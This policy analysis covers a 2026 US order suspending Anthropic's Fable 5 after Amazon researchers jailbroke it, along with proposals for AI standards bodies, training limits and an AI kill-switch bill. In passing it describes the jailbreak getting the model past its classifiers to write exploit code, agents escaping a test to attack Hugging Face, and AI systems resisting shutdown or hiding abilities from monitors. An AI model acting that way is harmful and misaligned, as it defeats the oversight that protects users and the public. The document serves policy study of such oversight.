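Researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, found a jailbreak within days. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on 11 June during a call about something else. They referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of every company's frontier models. Hindustan Times' *90-min ultimatum, tense calls, wellness retreat* cites a source who told Politico that Amazon was responding to the administration's request for feedback. At least five other companies called officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

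The administration and Anthropic disagree about what happened on 12 June. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. A source at the company said it had no warning until a call at 1 p.m. Eastern time, which gave it 90 minutes to take both models down because of an unspecified national security threat. Officials also claimed that Dario Amodei was unavailable at first because he was at a wellness retreat, which Anthropic called "absolutely false". Amodei then argued in three calls that the jailbreak was narrow, and did not withdraw the models. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m., and both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

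On either account, the government issued a binding order roughly 24 hours after Amazon's warning. By comparison, the FAA took three days to ground the 737 MAX after the second crash.

Amazon's report may not have been the only reason for the order. According to the White House, officials had threatened export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that an organisation with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos (Axios' *They screwed us* (2026)). A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the company had quickly cut off a telecommunications firm when the government asked. The National Security Agency was reportedly pushing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a source who said the order was partly a response to suspected use of Mythos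 by a China-linked group. Anthropic said the White House had not raised Chinese access to Mythos with it.

### The letter and the law behind it

Lutnick used an *is-informed letter*, a private notice that a company needs a licence for certain exports. The Commerce Department has often sent such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The letters take effect immediately, without the public consultation that a new regulation normally requires.

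This letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. Export law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, so the requirement covered foreigners living in America, including Anthropic's foreign staff. The letter did not bar Americans from using the models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality. Lutnick had warned of civil and criminal penalties, so the company switched both models off for everyone.

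Lutnick cited two legal grounds, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation on exports that might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's lawyers thought the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department some factual basis for worrying about such users, but they knew of no precedent for applying the regulation to every foreigner.

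A more basic doubt is whether using a model over the internet counts as receiving an export. The user types a request and gets an answer, while the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) stay on the company's servers. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department's export bureau said that remote use of cloud software is not an export. In January the House passed a bill to bring remote access under export law, which suggests that its supporters thought the law did not yet cover it.

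The department could reply that foreigners can copy a model's abilities by training their own models on its answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that this reply would be weak. Export rules do not treat sharing a program's machine-readable code with a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

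Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, finds the government's authority more plausible. He suggests that a model's answers might themselves count as controlled technology if they contain information needed for a cyberattack. But this would justify a ban on all foreign access only if Anthropic's safeguards were inadequate.

Anthropic had no clear way to appeal. It could apply for a licence, but no one had published the criteria for getting one. Airlines, by contrast, could have challenged the 737 MAX grounding in a federal appeals court. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, which probably left the court little to decide, as Salazar's withdrawal of the May moratorium had done in the Gulf case.

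### How strong the evidence was

Lutnick's letter gave no details of the danger, and officials described their evidence to Anthropic only orally, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company inferred the rest from a report it believed was the basis for the order. Neither Amazon nor the government appears to have published that report, so outsiders depend largely on Anthropic's description of it.

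Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's 12 June statement had mentioned only the flaws. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit code.

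Anthropic distinguishes a narrow jailbreak, which unlocks one behaviour, from a universal jailbreak, which unlocks a class of harmful ones. It had deliberately set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, and it argues that Amazon's method got past only this safety margin. Katie Moussouris, the head of a security company, read the report at Anthropic's invitation and largely agreed. She told Axios that the researchers had asked questions that people defending software normally ask.

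This is fairly good evidence that the demonstration itself was not dangerous. But Anthropic ran the comparison and chose the outside reader, and an attacker could still have taken the method further even though a weaker model succeeded at the same task. Anthropic responds that thousands of hours of testing before the release, some of it by the US government and Britain's AISI, found no universal jailbreak.

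The government does not seem to have published any analysis of its own. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary responsible for export controls, told Congress in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks. When asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he said that was the job of another part of the department and named CAISI, the testing centre. No other department had reviewed the order, and Kessler said this kind of letter did not need such a review.

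It is unclear what CAISI had concluded by 12 June. According to Anthropic, CAISI later tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, the government's own testers considered the original safeguards strong, although their weakness was the reason for the order.

### The government's case

Officials had a reasonable argument for acting before they were certain. Anthropic had said that models of this class were too dangerous for general release without safeguards, and now a company that both sides trusted had got past the safeguards. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said the administration asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and reluctantly imposed controls when he refused. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act* quotes a senior official calling the controls a "last resort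 after begging them for hours". In Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, an export lawyer defends the order, arguing that it is more cautious to stop the export first and settle the technical merits later.

China reasoned similarly about the 737 MAX. The argument is persuasive for the first few days, when a serious jailbreak could have spread among hackers before anyone understood it. It is weaker for the rest of the suspension, because Anthropic's engineers were in Washington by 14 June and could have helped the government compare Fable 5 with other models.

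Officials also explained why they had left rivals' models on sale. One told Axios that no other model surpassed the bar that Mythos had set, and that any model at that level would have to go through the administration. This could be true even if Anthropic's test results were right, because the government was judging everything Fable 5 could do without safeguards, while Anthropic was judging only what the jailbreak had exposed. The other models could do what Fable 5 did in Amazon's demonstration, but perhaps not what it could do with its safeguards removed altogether.

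The government's motives are hard to assess because it was already in a dispute with Anthropic. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused contract terms that would have allowed any lawful use of its models. Sacks denied that the dispute was connected to the suspension. Dean Ball, who briefly served in the Trump administration, wrote that he could not tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme hawkishness about national security. If the department had published a standard in advance, outsiders could at least have checked whether it treated Anthropic like any other developer.

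### How the suspension ended

The first talks failed. Officials reportedly wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts consider impossible for any current model. The eventual settlement was more modest. On 26 June Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Fable 5 remained restricted. Mythos 5 had weaker safeguards than Fable 5, but the government knew who would be using it.

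On 30 June, 18 days after his first letter, Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for both models, and Anthropic restored access the next day. By then the company had trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's method in more than 99% of cases, although it also interrupts harmless programming work more often. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic promised in exchange to search for security problems and fix them, help officials write standards for later models, and tell the government when it found malicious activity.

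Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), written by two lawyers, points out that Lutnick set no criteria for reimposing the controls and guaranteed no notice, hearing or appeal. The precise terms of Anthropic's commitments are also undisclosed.

### What the order could not reach

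The order did not require Anthropic to stop training new models. American staff could presumably also keep using Fable 5 and Mythos 5 inside the company, because the licence requirement applied only to foreigners. Excluding foreign staff would have slowed research if it had lasted, and Rozenshtein notes that it might have shut out some of the people needed to fix the safeguards.

The order also left every other model on the market, including Anthropic's own Opus 4.8. In the assurance game, Anthropic had to take the payoff of a developer that pauses alone. An American licence requirement could also do little about Kimi K2.7, whose developer is Chinese. A better-prepared American company might even comply without a general shutdown, by verifying its users' nationality and cutting off only foreigners.

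The suspension still affected other American developers. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, as the government had asked. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at [its] disposal" if they did not follow the supposedly voluntary review in the June executive order. A person familiar with the affair told Axios the result was "a de-facto licensing regime".

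Lutnick could in principle send every American frontier developer the same letter at once, which may be the fastest route under existing US law to a joint pause on release. But the courts would have to accept that remote access is an export, and the Commerce Department would need a reason that covered each company's model. Even then, the developers could continue training.

### Calls for a standard and a process

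Four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick 12 questions on 18 June in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked which technical evaluations supported the order, who took part in them, and whether the department had tested other models against the same standard. They also asked what the criteria were for restoring access and who would decide. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* also calls for public guidance on the threat, how a company could remove it, and whether other models might face the same restrictions.

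Anthropic did not dispute that the government should be able to block unsafe models. It asked for a statutory process that was transparent, grounded in technical facts and equally binding on all frontier developers. It also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a common scale for rating jailbreaks. The draft scale rates a jailbreak on how much more it lets an attacker do than existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort an attack would need, and how easily others could find the method. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's jailbreak would score low on the first measure because weaker models could do the same work.

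A government could set a threshold on such a scale, but the companies drafting the scale have an interest in a high threshold. Someone independent would also have to do the scoring. According to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026), Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an industry-funded standards body a month later, and Ted Lieu, one of the four House members, co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act.

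Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the order could discourage companies from being open with the government about their models. The order came even though Anthropic had let government testers examine Fable 5's safeguards before the launch and, according to a source close to the company, had announced the release date several times without hearing an objection. Kessler told Congress that he expected more rules on frontier releases but did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

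## Hassabis's proposal for an industry-funded standards body

Anthropic complained that the order against Fable 5 followed no published standard or fixed procedure. On 14 July 2026, two weeks after the government lifted the controls, Demis Hassabis proposed a permanent body that could provide both. Hassabis was then chief executive of Google DeepMind, which makes the Gemini models. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he called for the United States to set up a *self-regulatory organisation*, a private body, supervised by the government, that makes and enforces rules for the firms that fund it. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American stockbrokers.

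### What the body would test

The body would choose benchmarks (standard tests of ability) and decide what scores make a model "Frontier-class". Any company with such a model would count as a "Frontier Lab". The rules would apply to foreign models and to models that anyone can download, while weaker models from start-ups and universities would be exempt.

This definition measures ability directly, so a company could not avoid the rules by training a powerful model cheaply, as it might under a threshold based on computing power or spending. However, nobody can be sure a model is covered until someone runs the benchmarks, and by then the developer has done most of the training. A pause on training would therefore need a definition that applies earlier.

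At first, developers would volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, describes the period as at least 30 days, but Hassabis wrote "up to", so a developer could hand over its model five days before launch and still follow his plan. The tests would cover hacking, biological threats, and signs that a model deceives people or tries to get past its safeguards. The body would update the tests about every three months. It would consult developers when writing the early tests, and later write secret ones that developers could not train their models to pass.

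Once the tests proved "effective and robust", a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could release it in the United States. Hassabis gives no date for this change and does not say who would decide that the tests were good enough. Yoshua Bengio told Kahn's readers that he understood the practical case for starting with a voluntary scheme but wanted a precise plan for making it compulsory.

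In his essay, Hassabis proposes a board that would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers, but he doesn't say that independent members would hold a majority. He suggested that in an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, where he imagined winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, sitting beside people from industry and government. AI companies would provide most of the money because the body would need expensive specialists and a lot of computing power.

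### The clause about a slowdown

Hassabis writes that the framework could become stricter in a serious situation, "including coordinating a slowdown in development among the Frontier Labs if deemed necessary". He does not explain how the slowdown would work.

The clause does not specify whether the board, the government or the developers would decide that a slowdown was necessary, and it does not tie the decision to a failed test or any other finding. It mentions no penalty for a company that carries on, and it does not specify how much companies would have to slow down, for how long, or what would allow them to speed up again. The Next Web's *Demis Hassabis wants a Wall Street-style referee for AI* described the clause as "the power to hit pause", which goes further than Hassabis did, because someone can coordinate a slowdown without having power over companies that refuse to join.

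The compulsory test would not enable the body to make all developers stop training. Suppose developer A submits a model that deceives its testers, and the body refuses to let A release it in the United States. Developers B and C are still training similar models and have submitted nothing. The body can warn them that their models will probably fail too, but the framework's only sanction is exclusion from the American market, and B and C are not yet trying to sell anything. They could keep training and use the finished models internally.

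A warning might still be enough in the assurance game, especially if it came from a body that had already tested several developers' models, but it would not be enough in the prisoner's dilemma.

### How FINRA works

FINRA gets its authority from federal law. In 1938 Congress amended the Securities Exchange Act to let an association of brokers register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and discipline its members. FINRA took over this role in 2007. A broker that deals with the public generally has to be a member, so expulsion would put most firms out of business. FINRA inspects roughly 3,000 firms and enforces both its own rules and the securities laws. The SEC approves FINRA's rules, inspects FINRA and can overturn its decisions.

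Member firms fund FINRA through fees. Its public governors must outnumber its industry governors, according to *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, an article by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank.

If FINRA's enforcement staff suspect a violation and the firm does not settle, they take the case to a hearing panel. The panel can fine, suspend or expel the firm, order it to repay customers, or bar individuals from the industry. In a contested case, which can take years, the firm can appeal to FINRA's National Adjudicatory Council, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal appeals court.

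FINRA also has a much faster power that resembles a coordinated pause. If an extraordinary event threatens to seriously disrupt the market, FINRA can order all its members to stop trading a share that is not listed on an exchange. It did this in December 2022 with the share MMTLP, which angered many shareholders who could no longer sell. Every broker had to stop trading the share on the same day because one private body had judged it necessary. Obeying did the brokers little harm because they could carry on with the rest of their business, whereas a pause on training would stop frontier developers from doing their most important work.

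In 2024 a federal appeals court temporarily blocked FINRA from expelling a brokerage, Alpine Securities, before the SEC could review the decision. The court thought it was probably unconstitutional for a private body to put a company out of business without government review. A private AI body that ordered developers to stop immediately might face the same objection, even if Congress had given it the power. To avoid this, the body could recommend an emergency pause and an agency could order it within hours, as the FAA did with the 737 MAX.

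### FINRA's record

FINRA's critics mostly accuse it of being too lenient. Kahn cites Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, who said some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional multimillion-dollar fine than to follow the rules. Whistleblowers have accused it of doing little about problem brokers at major firms. FINRA can also label high-risk firms as "restricted", but it restricted none in the first year. SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises on securities lawsuits, found at least 13 firms that it thought deserved the label.

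Some of these critics have interests of their own, and SLCG's count depends on its reading of public records. But FINRA has also criticised itself. In 2009 a committee of its board examined its failure to stop Allen Stanford, who had sold about $7 billion of fraudulent certificates of deposit. FINRA's predecessor had received several credible warnings between 2003 and 2005 but did not pursue them properly, partly because staff doubted that the certificates were securities and therefore within their jurisdiction. An AI body whose charter mentions a slowdown only vaguely could hesitate because of similar doubts about its authority.

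*Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) quotes a harsher assessment from Better Markets, which campaigns for stricter financial regulation. Better Markets found "little evidence" that FINRA could police brokers adequately, even with SEC supervision, and expected an AI version without a supervising agency to be even weaker.

### What an AI body could copy, and what it would need from Congress

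The developers could copy FINRA's board structure and funding model without anyone's permission, and they could sign contracts that let the body inspect and fine them, but they could not force a rival to join. Expulsion from FINRA is a serious threat because the law requires brokers to belong, whereas a developer that left a voluntary AI body would lose mainly what Hassabis calls the "prestige" of being a Frontier Lab.

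FINRA's protection from antitrust law also depends on the SEC. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the exchange had ordered its members to cut their private telephone and telegraph links with a Texas broker. The Supreme Court held the exchange liable under antitrust law because nobody in government had the power to review such orders. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the court allowed exchange members to fix their commissions, normally an antitrust violation, because Congress had given the SEC direct authority over those rates. A slowdown that AI companies coordinated through a private body would look more like *Silver*. If a federal agency supervised the decision under a statute, the companies could use a defense closer to the one in *Gordon*.

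The supervisor would also need to understand AI. The SEC can check FINRA's work because it has regulated securities for over 90 years. Ramzanali and Lenhart argue that no public body yet has comparable technical and legal capacity for AI. Kahn writes that only the SEC has explicit statutory authority to supervise self-regulatory organisations, but Congress has set up similar arrangements elsewhere. For example, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission supervises a private corporation that writes and enforces reliability standards for the power grid. Congress could therefore choose a more suitable supervisor than the SEC, but it would have to pass a law to do so.

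In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Framework*, Steele (2026) draws the same lesson from finance, that self-regulation can be part of AI regulation but never all of it.

### Support and design criticisms

The proposal quickly won support from people who rarely agree. According to Kahn, Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella endorsed it, Altman called it "thoughtful", and Musk considered it a good starting point. Even David Sacks, who usually opposes anything like a licensing system, preferred it to direct government regulation. But these endorsements were of the general framework and don't commit any company to slow down when the body asks. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, reportedly told President Trump in a private call that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea.

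Nguyen and colleagues accept the FINRA model as a reasonable start and criticise what Hassabis left undecided. They do not discuss the slowdown clause, but their proposal on access bears directly on it. Developers now usually grant access for one release at a time. Nguyen and colleagues propose agreements that tie several years of funding to several years of access, including access to models the company uses only internally, so that a company could not quietly withdraw either. Without such access, a standards body could hardly know when to call for a slowdown.

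Their other point is that models change between tests, and results often come without any estimate of their uncertainty. They want the body to state plainly that its early findings are provisional, and to certify a company's procedures and continuous monitoring instead of a single version of a model. Calling the findings provisional is honest, but it would make a slowdown harder to justify, because a developer asked to stop would quote the body's own warning about its tests.

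They also propose dividing the work. Money from outside the industry would pay for writing the standards, because companies might shape rules they had paid for. The companies would fund shared testing tools, and organisations such as the RAND Corporation would run the evaluations. Since the results might reveal how to attack a country's computers, a small group with security clearance would handle the secret details, and the public would see only general ratings. This division would make the body more trustworthy but possibly slower, since a warning might have to pass through several organisations before anyone acted on it.

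### Gadinis's accounting model

In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (2026), Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis objects to the government's role in any FINRA-style plan. He reads *Trump v. Slaughter*, a Supreme Court decision of June 2026, as putting every federal agency except the Federal Reserve under the president's control. A president who opposed slowing AI could then dismiss the officials supervising an AI regulator. FINRA's governors do not work for the president, but the SEC commissioners who approve its rules could be dismissed.

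He prefers an independent board that writes standards, with outside auditors to check that developers follow them. His example is international accounting. In 1973 the profession set up a committee in London to write standards, and for a quarter of a century it was, in his words, "a club". The SEC refused to recognise the committee's rules until the committee changed. In 2001 the body separated from the industry that paid for it. Its board members began working full-time, gave up their ties to accounting firms, and took salaries from a foundation they did not control. From 2009 a group of securities regulators could veto appointments to the board, but had no other power over it. More than 140 jurisdictions now require its standards.

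This addresses the problem of political control well, and the history suggests that governments can make an industry body more independent by withholding recognition. It is less useful for a pause. Accounting boards often spend years on a standard, and an auditor who finds a violation can refuse to approve a company's accounts but cannot close its factories. Accounting standards also bind companies because securities laws and stock exchanges require audited accounts. An AI board would need similar laws, or large customers that refused to buy unaudited models. Gadinis's board could still usefully specify in advance which findings should trigger a pause, leaving an agency or a court to order it.

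### From a White House plan to a private body

Hassabis told Axios that he wanted the body working before the end of 2026. Three days after his essay appeared, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped draft a similar plan for an AI regulator that would report to the SEC. According to the report, reprinted in Claims Journal as *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), the SEC's exact role and the funding were unclear. Gadinis later described the Treasury's version as reporting to a Treasury official instead of the SEC.

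The plan stalled, which 李 attributes in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* to opposition from Zuckerberg and from Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia. The White House had drafted an executive order, but told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government became more involved. By October, Bessent was saying that the companies should regulate themselves and that executives who wanted slower development should slow down, according to Sada El-Balad's *وزير الخزانة الأمريكي : التحذيرات من مخاطر الذكاء الاصطناعي "مبالغ فيها وغير مفيدة*.

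The three companies decided to go ahead without the government. On 15 September, OpenAI confirmed that they were working on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported the body's tentative name, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), and a planned launch by the end of the year or early in 2027.

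SAFA would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting accidents, and would certify outside auditors. The companies had not decided whether SAFA should run tests itself or leave them to CAISI. 李 names former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice among the possible leaders and METR's founder Beth Barnes among the possible scientific advisers, though the companies had not yet approached all the candidates. The companies did not expect to include Meta in the first round of assessments. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) adds that nobody had set out SAFA's enforcement powers.

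Under the reported plan, SAFA would therefore share FINRA's label of self-regulator but lack both the compulsory membership and the supervising agency that give FINRA its force. SAFA's reported tasks also do not include coordinating a slowdown. According to CNA, the White House Accord's signatories are due to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026, so the first auditors may start work before SAFA exists to certify them.

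Hassabis, who had offered DeepMind's cooperation, stepped down as its chief executive in August, during a restructuring that followed model delays and several prominent departures, according to *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026). He now chairs DeepMind and is chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company, as *Demis Hassabis prevê IA com capacidades humanas em dois a três anos* (Exame, 2026) reports. He has continued to argue for outside checks, calling in October for a certification process that could adapt quickly as risks change and for an eventual international framework, according to *Google DeepMind chief warns AI hacks are just the beginning* (The News International).

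Congress has not passed the statute, and the Senate left for its pre-election recess without advancing a comprehensive AI package. MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* describes an alternative from Senator Maria Cantwell, in which NIST would write the safety standards and independent auditors would verify that developers met them before release. As of early December, SAFA does not appear to have published a charter or a list of founding members.

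## Proposals for a federal agency that can block training

Congress could give a federal agency the power to stop AI work instead of leaving the decision to a private body such as SAFA. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein and several members of Congress all published such plans in 2026. The plans differ mainly in what has to happen before the government can act, and most would let it stop only one developer at a time.

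### Amodei's June proposal

On 10 June 2026, Anthropic asked Congress to require independent safety tests and let the government block or delay dangerous releases (Quartz, 2026). In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explained that he had previously supported only transparency laws because nobody knew what form AI's dangers would take, so an early law might have created useless paperwork and missed the real risks. The hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview convinced him that the dangers were now clear enough for binding rules. He modeled his proposal on the FAA because it can keep an unsafe aircraft from entering service or ground it later.

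Under this plan, outside testers would examine every model above a computing threshold for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The testers could work for a government agency or for private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. If they found an unacceptable risk, the government could block or reverse the model's release. Amodei wanted the law to limit this power to the four dangers and to protect companies against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Two days later, the Commerce Department suspended Fable 5 without these protections.

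The June plan did not let the government stop training or internal use. An AI model can cause harm before anyone sells it, as OpenAI's agents did in July when they attacked Hugging Face. The comparison with aircraft supports the plan's limit but leaves out this risk, because an aircraft cannot crash while it is still being designed.

### What the November version added

In his essay of 30 November, Amodei extended the blocking power to training and internal use. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, summarises the essay in detail. Developers would have to assess risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally. Evaluators from the government or licensed private organisations would work inside each company, much as bank supervisors do. The government could then stop a model that posed an unacceptable risk, subject to an administrative process defined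 in the law.

Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI, quoted by Common Dreams, says this goes well beyond the only federal bill that Anthropic's lobbyists had promoted. That bill, an industry draft from October, seems to be the one described earlier, which required an imminent danger and a judge's order. Amodei has promised to make lobbying for his new principles one of his top priorities, but Bullock predicts that the company will not do so.

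### The waiting period

Amodei also proposed a legal speed limit on recursive self-improvement. After finishing a significantly more capable frontier model, a developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later models, and an agency could extend the wait substantially. Work on safety and security would probably be exempt. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* quotes him as wanting to prevent the process "from accelerating out of control". He compared the wait to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor.

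The comparison is apt because a fixed wait slows fast development much more than slow development. A developer that takes *T* days to build each generation of models, then waits *W* days before starting the next, completes 365/(*T* + *W*) generations a year. If *T* is 180, a 90-day wait reduces the rate from about 2 generations a year to 1.4. If AI has cut *T* to 30, the same wait reduces the rate from about 12 to 3. With a 90-day wait, the developer cannot exceed about four generations a year, however fast the AI works.

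In practice it would slow companies less than this, because staff and older models could keep working on the next generation during the wait. Even in the simple calculation, the developer goes from 1.4 generations a year to 3 as AI speeds up its work. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety non-profit, similarly objects that nothing in Amodei's plan would stop progress from "dramatically accelerating".

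Some evidence suggests that the acceleration has begun. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that METR found Anthropic's models improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed perhaps 80% of the speed-up to AI doing AI research, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative.

The agency would have to define "significantly more capable", or a developer could avoid the wait by making many small improvements. It would also need a clear starting date, since a company might otherwise start using a nearly finished model. It would rely heavily on the evaluators inside each company to notice a breach.

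### A waiting period compared with a declared pause

Suppose developers A, B and C finish new models two months apart, and the law imposes a 90-day wait. Suppose also that a pause authority responds to an alarming test result on 15 March by stopping all frontier training and all use of new models for AI research for 90 days. Any waiting periods continue to run during the pause.

| | Developer A | Developer B | Developer C |
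|---|---|---|---|
| Finishes its new model | 1 January | 1 March | 1 May |
| May use it for AI research under the waiting period | 1 April | 30 May | 30 July |
| On 15 March, without a pause | Is waiting | Is waiting | Is still training |
| With the pause | May use its model from 13 June | May use its model from 13 June | Resumes training on 13 June and finishes on 30 July |

With only the waiting period, the three are never all waiting on the same day, and A and B can keep training other models while they wait. If the alarming result on 15 March concerned a danger in training, the waiting period would not stop C.

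The pause stops every company at once but affects them unevenly. It delays A's use of its new model for research by 73 days and B's by only 14, because both were already waiting, while C loses 90 days of training. A waiting period affects the companies more evenly, since each waits equally long after finishing, and A keeps its 59-day lead over B. It also requires no announcement and no judgement that an emergency exists. In the assurance game, if developers believed the law was enforced, each could expect its rivals to wait because the law already required it.

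### Blocking a model that lacks safeguards

In the last part of Amodei's plan, an agency would set capability thresholds and the safety and security measures required above each one. It could block the training or use of a model that passed a threshold without those measures, even if the model posed no imminent danger. Amodei named CAISSI, the government's testing centre, as a suitable agency. He prefers this to a cap on computing power, which would slow careful and careless companies equally.

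Suppose the agency requires any model able to break into well-defended networks to be stored so securely that a foreign government could not steal it. Developer A's model reaches that level in January, but A's security is too weak, so the agency stops the model. Developer B's model reaches the same level in March, and B may continue under the same standard because it has already built the required protection.

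If nobody knows how to build the required safeguard, every developer has to stop when it reaches the threshold. That would amount to a joint pause that begins on a different date for each company. The leader would stop first and lose its advantage as the others caught up, so it would have a strong reason to argue for a higher threshold or to find the missing safeguard.

Blocking training is harder than blocking release because the agency has to act before it can test the finished model. It could test unfinished versions or rely on the developer's own risk assessment. The newsletter thezvi expresses doubt that anyone could specify an assessment that a determined company could not manipulate, and raises the question of who would decide whether an assessment was good enough.

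### Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a narrower plan on 23 July. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require companies to keep the technical ability to shut down their models, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown. The bill covers systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, that the company offers to others, and that earned the company at least $500 million in the previous year.

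The secretary would first consult the Commerce Department and the Director of National Intelligence, and determine that a "covered incident" had occurred. One kind is unintended behaviour by an AI system that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million of damage. The other kinds require no harm, and occur when a system interferes with a lawful instruction to shut down, hides its abilities or actions from a monitoring mechanism, or pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

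The secretary's response would have to be proportionate. The secretary could order the company to cut off particular users, stop the system from answering requests, or shut it down completely. The bill does not mention stopping training. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and records, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. The department would check compliance by audit or inspection.

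A company would have to obey an order while it appealed. It could petition the secretary within 48 hours, and the petition would count as refused if the secretary didn't answer within five days. It could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days, the same period that airlines had to challenge the 737 MAX order. The penalty for defying an order could reach $20 million a day. That equals the daily revenue of a company with annual revenue of $7.3 billion, so a larger company might find it cheaper to pay than to obey. But the Attorney General could ask a court to enforce the order.

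The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) presents the bill as establishing a graduated response, "from initial slow down to a full shutdown". Under the bill's text, however, the secretary only has to consider, when writing the rules, requiring companies to be able to respond in stages to a credible risk of an incident. A company might start by slowing the system's answers, limiting users or reducing its computing power, then disable one dangerous ability, suspend the system or shut it down. It might also move important services to a backup or an earlier version, which matters if a hospital or power company depends on the model. The secretary can issue an emergency order only after an incident, not in response to a credible risk alone.

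Lieu's office says the bill addresses both the Hugging Face attack and the Fable 5 affair, but this is doubtful. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face attack involved an unreleased model and began inside a test, which the bill excludes. The government could reply that the agents were no longer in a test once they escaped, but the model would still have been unreleased. In the Fable 5 affair, Amazon's researchers found a weakness in the model's safeguards, but the model had done nothing that clearly counts as an incident.

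### Sunstein's AI Regulatory Commission

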